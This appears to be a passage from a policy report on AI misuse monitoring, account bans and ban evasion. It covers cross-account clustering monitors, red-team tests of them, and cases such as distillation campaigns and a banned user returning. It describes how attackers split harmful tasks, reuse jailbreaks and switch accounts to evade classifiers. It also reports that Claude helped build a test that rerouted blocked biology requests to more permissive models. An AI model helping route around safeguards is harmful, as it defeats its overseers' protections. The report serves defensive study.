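The detector kept a separate history for each user, so an attacker could get an empty history by opening a new account. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposed another defense for image classifiers, found that the 2019 detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore get past it. Harmless queries can also be similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera that doesn't move.

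Attackers can also divide harmful work they give to language models, which makes it harder to spot. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared how well a safety classifier recognized ordinary jailbreaks and harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking questions. The score was the chance that the classifier would rate a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided tasks. Training it on examples of each kind of attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

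They then tried judging each user instead of each prompt. Their monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and asked a language model whether, taken together, they suggested misuse. With a large model as the judge, the score on divided tasks rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a smaller model they trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

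This defense works only if the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could keep switching accounts, but argue that this takes money and effort, particularly if the provider checks payment details, and that frequent switching may also look unusual. They suggest that providers make throwaway accounts harder to get.

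Cost is the weaker part of this argument, because a state-sponsored group could easily afford phone verification at current prices. The point about unusual behavior is better supported, because Twitter found most of the merchants' fake accounts from patterns in how the accounts were registered. But per-user monitoring is much less useful to a provider if accounts are cheap, no matter how good the monitor is.

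Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, improved on per-session checks but did not remove this dependence. They first tested nine models on two harmful tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the whole task was in one request and 37.4 percent when it was spread over separate sessions. The effect varied widely between models, and some, such as GPT-5.4, were no easier to misuse this way.

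Their monitor uses expert-written lists of the components that particular kinds of attack require. It records which components each user has obtained from the model across all sessions, and flags the user once they have obtained a set share of any one list. In a test on 336 cases, it caught 75.0 percent of attacks, while a monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6 percent. At least 95 percent of each monitor's flags were correct, but that share would be much lower in real traffic, where attackers are rare.

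The monitor can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and it is designed for attackers who stay on one account. Isak and Dressman suggest that later versions could link accounts by payment method, device or internet address. Linking by internet address might not have helped much against the espionage group, which Graham says sent its traffic through a disguised network it controlled.

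### Linking requests by what they contain

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, took a different approach. Their monitor compares each request with requests from all other users, so it doesn't need to know that two accounts belong to the same person. (Davis Brown also led the 2025 benchmark.)

A standard safety monitor first gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The monitor sorts earlier conversations into *clusters*, or groups of similar ones, and keeps an average embedding for each cluster. It then looks for the cluster closest to the new request:

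j* = argmax_j ⟨e_t, c_j⟩

Here e_t is the embedding of the new request and c_j is the average embedding of cluster j. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when the two embeddings are more alike, and j* is the cluster with the largest inner product. If that match is too weak, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j*, and the monitor updates that cluster's average.

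Comparing a new request with clusters of earlier conversations is much faster than comparing it with every conversation. If a provider had sorted a million conversations into 5,000 clusters, each new request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Re-sorting all the conversations after every request would take far longer still, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of conversations.

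For most requests, the process ends there. The monitor calls a second language model only if a request is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if the request's cluster contains enough suspicious material from other sessions. A cluster meets this second condition when its highest scores add up to more than a threshold and several of its earlier conversations are individually suspicious.

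Suppose the monitor refuses any single request that scores above 0.8, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five accounts in a cluster each send one request that scores 0.45. None of the requests would be refused alone, but their scores add up to 2.25, so the second model reviews the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the latest request. It is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

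The second model is needed because many people ask similar questions for ordinary reasons. Hundreds of students might ask about the same security assignment the evening before it is due. Their requests would form a tight cluster, and telling it apart from an attack requires reading the requests.

The monitor has to keep excerpts from earlier conversations, so it could not work for a provider that deletes all conversations immediately. This need to keep data was part of Anthropic's case for storing Fable 5 data for 30 days. The monitor also only refuses requests, so the provider would still have to decide whether to ban the accounts in a suspicious cluster, some of which might belong to innocent people.

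### Fifty attacks hidden in ordinary traffic

Brown and colleagues first tested a standard monitor, which judges each conversation alone. They used difficult problems from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition challenges, and built an attack that split each problem across accounts. At modest false-positive rates, the monitor caught nearly all of the attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts.

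The monitor also caught divided attacks later. On average, it stopped single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still trying to gain access, but a divided attack could complete essentially the whole exploit before the monitor detected it.

The researchers then hid 50 divided attacks in simulated traffic assembled from existing records of AI coding tools and web assistants doing harmless work. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, and repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. The standard and linking monitors used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge conversations.

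| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linking | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the clearest benefit. Both monitors could catch 85 percent of the attacks, but the linking monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, it would interrupt about 1,170, compared with about 2,450 for the standard monitor. Even the lower rate would mean many interruptions for a company with millions of users.

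The definition of "caught" is generous, because refusing one request does not end an attack running on several accounts. A refusal would probably make the next request harder to get through, since the evidence stays with the cluster, but the test did not measure how many attacks failed as a result.

Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before detection. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the number fell from 37.2 with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the linking one, which they summarize as detection about 30 percent earlier. Attacks that a monitor missed entirely counted at their full length, so the improvement comes partly from catching more attacks and partly from catching them sooner. For the espionage campaign, a 30 percent reduction would have turned two weeks into about ten days, still enough time for several break-ins.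 But the linking monitor is designed to refuse requests as they arrive, without waiting for an investigation.

The extra checking caused negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic. The rest had to wait while the second model read other people's conversations.

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. In the table, the linking monitor could catch around 85 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 3 percent or less when there were 10 harmless conversations per attack conversation, but it needed a rate of 4.30 percent when there were 100. This is probably because more harmless traffic includes more harmless requests that resemble an attacker's.

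Harmless sessions are likely to outnumber attacks by much more in real traffic than in either test. In the earlier Fable 5 example, attackers were behind one session in 10,000. A provider could raise that share by running the monitor only on relevant traffic. If one session in 100 concerned computer security, and all the attacks were among them, there would be about 100 harmless sessions for each attack, the same as in the harder test. This filtering would work less well for attacks whose parts do not look related to security.

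### Attackers who reused their jailbreaks

Six members of the research team then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Unlike real attackers, they could see the suspicion scores and which cluster the monitor had put each request in. They could also erase the monitor's record of their attempts and start again.

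The exercise showed that related requests sometimes ended up in neighboring clusters, which delayed a review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory so long that they caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters at once, remove duplicates and put the most suspicious evidence first.

The monitor's designers built it to catch divided attacks and were surprised that it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. When red-team members switched to a new user ID, they tended to reuse variants of jailbreaks they had already tried. A standard monitor would treat each variant as a single odd request from a new user, but the linking monitor could compare it with several earlier versions from other accounts.

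The data on flags support this explanation. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, both for divided attacks and for ordinary jailbreaks. Activity within the same conversation also raised the flagging rate at first, but the rate soon leveled off. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82 percent) in which red-team members tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 in which they divided a task within one conversation.

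It makes sense that people would reuse jailbreaks. The red team could get new IDs freely, but working jailbreaks were too hard to find to abandon whenever it switched IDs.

Real attackers may be more careful than the red-team members, who co-wrote the paper and had no accounts of their own to lose, so had less reason to hide the connection between their attempts. Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works very hard to disguise their requests, or has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping similar queries largely stopped known automated attacks, but that attackers who adapted to the defense could still succeed.

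### A new account without a clean record

When a provider counts flags separately for each account, an attacker can reset the count by opening a new account. Cross-account monitoring keeps the evidence from the old account and adds to it as soon as the new account sends a similar request. The attacker therefore has to change accounts and also replace the jailbreak, or at least disguise it.

Linking accounts can greatly increase the number of bans. In the earlier example, each attempt had about a 22 percent chance of leading to a ban. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, each from a different account. If the provider cannot link the accounts, it will close about two of them on average, and the attacker can carry on with the rest. If it can link all ten, it has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one and can then close the others, so the attacker loses about nine on average. If it has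 only a 50 percent chance of linking each account to one it has caught, the attacker loses about six on average.

At $1 an account, losing nine accounts instead of two costs the attacker an extra $7, so linking accounts adds too little expense to deter a well-funded group. The lost time can be a much greater burden, even if the group orders its accounts in bulk. If all the accounts in a batch use the same jailbreak, the provider can close them together, and a second batch will be of little use until the attacker finds another way past the safeguards.

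Linking accounts would matter most in very long searches. On the assumptions used earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack would have required 33,000 accounts sending 20 queries each. A reviewer of any one account would have little evidence of the attack, while a monitor that compared the accounts would have all 660,000 queries from the search. An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to make the queries look unrelated.

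A provider that has linked several accounts also has to decide when to close them. Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts as it found them, which limited what each could do but may have warned the operators that an investigation was under way. Waiting until investigators have found the whole network gives less warning but lets the attack continue. Chen and colleagues suggested a compromise for image classifiers, in which the provider would ban an attacker after a random number of further queries so that the attacker could not tell which query had given them away.

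This works against deterrence, which depends on attackers knowing the risk. Someone who loses ten accounts for no apparent reason may blame the merchant who sold them and buy ten more. A provider could publicize that it links accounts while keeping its methods secret. Anthropic did something similar when it published its report on the espionage campaign.

The evidence also stays with the provider that collected it, so an attacker who moves to a rival company starts with a clean record unless the two companies share information. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic took steps to pass technical indicators of the attacks to other AI developers with which it had threat-sharing agreements, so they could look for the same group among their own users.

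## What attackers did after they were banned

After banning an attacker, a company can usually see what they do next only if they return and the company recognizes them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot about what attackers did before a ban but much less about what they did afterward. Most known cases involve attackers who carried on, partly because those who give up leave nothing to report.

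### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is not random, because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the activity under MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It is also a tiny fraction of all the accounts Anthropic banned in that time, though that total covers violations of every kind.

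Most of these users were preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to write malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Skill made little difference to the number of techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

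Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers also shifted towards work inside networks they had already broken into. Their use of Claude to find valid accounts there rose 8.9 percent, while their use of it for phishing fell 8.6 percent.

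Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, and successful deterrence could explain part of it too. Suppose Anthropic caught 100 users of medium or higher risk and 200 low-risk users in the first half of the year. If fear of a ban then kept 120 low-risk users from trying, and nothing else changed, Anthropic would catch 100 and 80 in the second half. The riskier group's share would rise from 33 to 56 percent without anyone becoming more dangerous. Deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because Guru and colleagues also saw a growing number of attackers ask for help inside networks. But a rising share of dangerous users among banned accounts does not show that bans are failing.

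The study also could not show that bans work. Everyone in it went ahead and misused Claude, and it leaves out people who never tried because they expected a ban, people who stopped after a warning and people Anthropic never caught. It also treats each account as one attacker, so someone who came back after a ban could appear twice. The study does not report how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic had banned before, which would have been the most useful number for judging what a ban achieves.

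A company could learn more by randomly varying how soon flagged users receive a warning, as the Czech speeding study did with tickets, and then comparing how often each group tried again. It would still mistake users who had moved to another company's model for users who had given up.

### Back within days

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse. Most of the write-ups end with the ban and the changes Anthropic made to its detection systems, but a few also describe what happened afterward.

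The most detailed case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to study changes that help it spread and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic was worried enough to investigate further. It found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

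Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, helped partners take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists were still reaching Claude at that point through business partners that stored no data.

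This response was far more thorough than closing one account, but it seems to have delayed the operator by only days. In the earlier example based on Clymer and colleagues' risk model, a two-day delay per ban made a large difference because the attacker lost 12 accounts one after another. A single delay of a few days would matter much less to a research program that runs for years.

The classifier had a more lasting effect than the bans. The operator replaced the accounts needed for programming, but changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models and set up a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this software because the operator described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

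Some attackers prepare for bans. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented news stories supporting the Awami League, a political party. Anthropic banned the accounts and said it expected the operator to try again, so it built a detector for the operation's habits. OpenAI also planned for people to return when it banned a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, in August 2026, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

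A company can sometimes warn its rivals about an attacker who comes back. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic learned only from this tip that a Claude account was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50. The posts praised a government minister, attacked the opposition, and were written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic put the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their content spreads. It is not clear whether the operator turned to Claude because of a ban or had been using both companies' models all along, but in either case OpenAI's bans had not ended the operation.

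### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

The most serious known case of someone returning after a ban involved one person who did not use a reseller. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

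OpenAI found that account in June 2025 through automated tools and human investigators who look for people using its models to further violence, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company considered telling the police but decided her activity did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk to others. It later said it tries not to report people too readily, partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

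The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government said OpenAI staff did not mention the account when they met its officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged earlier. The following day, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

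Later that month, OpenAI told Canada's artificial intelligence minister that the shooter had used a second account. She had evaded the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and OpenAI found the second one only after the police released her name (CP24, 2026). OpenAI then shared the account with the police.

OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans, prioritize the most dangerous offenders, strengthen its rules for contacting police, and set up a direct point of contact for Canadian police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company said it would have told police about the shooter's activity if these measures had been in place earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and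 yet grossly insufficient".

Losing an account is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to die in an attack, however much a replacement costs. In a case like this, monitoring is useful mainly because it can alert someone who can intervene. A ban without a report to the police can make intervention harder, because it ends the conversations that reviewers were worried about. Unless the company recognizes the person's next account, it will not see whether the danger is growing.

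Reporting more people also has drawbacks. If one in 1,000 users banned over violent conversations went on to attack someone (an invented rate), reporting all of them would send the police to 999 others for each attacker. Some visits would help people in distress, but others would frighten people who had been writing fiction or venting anger. Nobody can be sure that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But OpenAI's description of its new measures implies that its old threshold for reporting was too high, and the shooter's second account shows that the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

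### Work that continued without the account

A banned user's work may continue even if the user never returns. A consultant who was probably working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The software could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted further design work. But the finished system ran on the intelligence service's own premises with a local AI model, and Anthropic acknowledged that its enforcement did "not affect the deployed product".

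A group in northern Yemen had also made itself less dependent on Claude before it lost access. It was using Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

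In both cases, an earlier ban would have achieved more because the users needed Claude most while they were writing the software. Each component they finished left them with less to lose from a ban.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance system, then at the pilot stage, to sort social-media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the work to a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. It found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the system against real targets, and it reports no attempt by the banned user to return. No published case comes closer to showing that a ban stopped a project. But journalists had described a very similar S2T product in February 2023, so the company could probably build such systems without Claude.

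According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which is how OpenAI learned that Chinese law enforcement had apparently launched the campaign without ChatGPT. The reports described a wider effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI then banned the account.

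In other cases, the harm came before the ban. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist spent a month targeting European political parties, media and think tanks, using access to Claude stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker pursued 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and then built a website where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Cutting off the attacker's access to Claude could not recover any of this data.

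A month is long compared with the time these attacks take. In a separate set of intrusions, criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They used one victim's stolen access to Claude for roughly three weeks. An attacker working eight hours a day could carry out more than 50 three-hour intrusions in three weeks. Few would go so smoothly, but even a ban within a day or two can be too late for the first victims.

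How much attackers lose with an account also depends on what they used it for. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5 on the Breakout Scale. The operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation therefore mostly lost help with writing reports. Losing an account would have hurt the operator in Bangladesh much more, because Claude wrote nearly everything that operation published.

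### Why no attacker used Fable

Anthropic states that only one of the misuse cases in its September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Strict safeguards and the threat of a ban may have deterred attackers from using its strongest models, but there are several other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is timing. Because of its June release and suspension, Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers. Many of the operations had ended before its release, including four of the five biology cases, in which Anthropic banned or discovered the users in May.

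The short time Fable 5 was available could explain its absence from the report's cases if its share of use was small, but timing alone would hardly explain it if the share was large. Apart from distillation, the report describes about 37 cases. Suppose attackers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, and Fable 5 accounted for a tenth of all use during the roughly one quarter of the period when it was available. Each case would then have had a 2.5 percent chance of involving it, and the chance that none of the 37 did would be 0.975^37, or about 39 percent, even if nothing had deterred anyone. If Fable 5 had accounted for four-tenths of use, the chance would fall to about 2 percent. These figures are rough because the real share of use is unknown and Anthropic chose the cases for their interest, not at random.

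There were no Mythos cases because only a small group of trusted organizations could use those models. Attackers were still interested in restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable 5, though the 30-day storage rule should have made it easier to find than misuse of older models. Because of Fable 5's fallback, some of the misuse that Anthropic recorded on Opus may have begun as an attempt on Fable.

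Many attackers had no need for a stronger model. Any recent model can easily write 50 political posts. In one biology case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers did not block it because the research focused on weakening a virus. A user who can get that much from Opus has little reason to test the safeguards on Fable.

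The best evidence that safeguards changed anyone's behavior comes from two other users. One was a scientist planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks in the spring of 2026. The scientist used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of research. Anthropic judged that the scientist received mainly clerical help. The other was Zhipu, the Chinese AI company in the distillation case, which gave up on Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

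Both users continued their misuse on a model that was easier to misuse. They switched because their answers were blocked or degraded, and there is no sign that fear of losing an account influenced them. The lack of Fable cases is therefore weak evidence that bans deter anyone. It is somewhat better evidence that classifiers push people towards weaker models, which can greatly reduce the harm if the weaker model is bad at the task.

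### The limit set by open-weight models

A banned attacker who moves to a rival company may face another ban there. One who moves to an open-weight model faces no bans at all, and FAR.AI has needed only hours to break such a model's safeguards. This puts a ceiling on how much any ban can cost an attacker:

C_max = V_monitored − V_open

V_monitored is what the attacker expects to gain from using a monitored model, before accounting for bans. V_open is what they expect to gain from using the best open-weight model, after accounting for the hardware and setup work. If bans reduce the attacker's gain from the monitored model by more than the difference between the two, C_max, a sensible attacker switches to the open-weight model.

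Suppose a criminal expects to earn $50,000 with a monitored model and $42,000 with an open-weight one. The criminal would accept losing up to $8,000 to bans, the price of 400 accounts at $20 each, before switching to the open-weight model. If bans cost $16,000, the criminal would switch and commit the crime anyway, and the victims would be little better off. If a better open-weight model raised the $42,000 to $49,000, the criminal would switch once bans cost more than $1,000, even though the provider's monitoring had not changed.

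The published cases suggest that the gap between Claude and free models is still large for difficult technical work. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days of being banned. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses while also running a model on an internal network. Both would have had little reason to use Claude if a free model did everything they wanted.

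Propagandists who are banned from a frontier model probably lose almost nothing by switching to a weaker one. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that published them seemed to matter more than the text, so a weaker model would probably have worked just as well. Some operators already use several models routinely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' models.

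Attackers can use different kinds of models for different stages of an operation. The Malian consultant used Claude to build the surveillance system and a local model to run it. Bans can make the building stage harder, where the stronger model helps most, but they cannot stop the system once it is running on a local model. As open-weight models improve, attackers will be able to do more of the building with them too.

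When banned attackers move to other tools, AI companies also lose information about them. OpenAI learned about the Chinese campaign because someone involved in it asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork, and Anthropic could warn others about the missile group because the group had used Claude. An operation that runs entirely on its own hardware sends no requests to either company. This is a reason to investigate a network thoroughly before closing its accounts when the delay would cause little harm, but it doesn't justify letting a dangerous user continue.

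A ban can still delay an attacker. If open-weight models take a year to match a monitored model, an attacker who loses access to that model may have to wait up to a year for an equivalent. That could be long enough for a company to fix a software vulnerability. The delay would help much less against a biological threat, since a new vaccine or treatment can take many years to develop.

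## Networks that replace banned accounts: illicit distillation and stolen credentials

Some attackers use resellers who replace banned accounts for them. Others use someone else's account, so the owner suffers the ban. In both cases, a ban disrupts the attacker less than it would if they had to open each new account themselves.

The best-documented users of resold accounts are AI companies accused of distilling a competitor's model, which means training their own model on its answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation *illicit* when a company covertly distills another company's model on an industrial scale.

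Distillation trains a copy of a model on examples of the original's output, and it needs a great many of them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers querying a model millions of times to build a dataset. This gives the provider plenty of time to notice the activity, but distillation is still hard to deter with account bans because the attacker is a company that can afford thousands of accounts and expects to save far more on research and computing.

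### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected more than 13 million, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) 3.4 million, and DeepSeek 150,000.

That was in February. On June 10, Anthropic wrote to the US Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. The company alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

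By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven companies: the original three plus Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

Bans and public exposure had evidently not driven these companies away. DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Anthropic had also improved its detection, so some of the increase may be activity it would have missed before. The Alibaba figures are ambiguous in the same way. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May or later, the September total includes another 122 million. Either the operators more than tripled their daily rate after June 5, or Anthropic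 had at first recognized only part of their traffic.

Alibaba's operators used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February statement | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
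| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 270 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests over ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 |

The figures are approximate, except for Zhipu's first two and Moonshot's 5,380 accounts. A low number in the last column could mean that Anthropic closed the accounts early, or that the operators spread their requests thinly to avoid attention.

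Accounts were probably a modest part of the expense. Alibaba's 25,000 accounts would have cost $25,000 in total at $1 each, or $500,000 at $20 each. At an invented rate of five cents per exchange, usage fees for the 28.8 million exchanges would have been $1.44 million. The accounts would have added less than 2 percent to those fees at the lower price and about a third at the higher one. Even $500,000 seems unlikely to stop a company the size of Alibaba.

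### How Anthropic recognized the campaigns

A distiller's prompts can look harmless individually. In one example based on real prompts, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with clear reasoning, as many customers might. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

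Other evidence connected the accounts to one another and then to a company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers. It matched similar metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

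Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax clearly still had plenty of working accounts.

Anthropic alleges that some of the later traffic came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and used the resulting exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Because ordinary people had written these requests, a classifier that read only the text would have had difficulty distinguishing them from ordinary use.

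### Resellers who expect to be banned

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so companies and individuals there buy it through resellers, some of them known as "transfer stations". These businesses run large networks of accounts under false identities, often pay for the accounts with stolen cards, and pass customers' requests through them. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

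Bans are a routine part of operating for such a business. Anthropic acknowledges that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place", and Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says the replacement takes hours. A US government advisory describes operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

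Resellers also spread the cost of replacing accounts over many customers. A Chinese app studio that Anthropic banned had used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake dating personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Alibaba's second pool included accounts that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A new customer can therefore use a large network without building one, and cutting off one customer may not shut the network down.

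This sharing makes a reseller more efficient, but it can also help the provider recognize the reseller's next accounts. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and Anthropic connected the reseller's logins to equipment used by an account network it had already banned.

Resellers can supply a distiller that has no account, because some save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such exchanges, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The shell company offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. When a company buys exchanges secondhand, the provider can close only the accounts of the reseller that collected them.

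US companies tried to tighten access after early reports of distillation by DeepSeek. A House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries abroad, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Users appear to have moved from direct accounts to resold ones, though the committee's finding does not establish how many gave up instead.

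### The accusations and the replies

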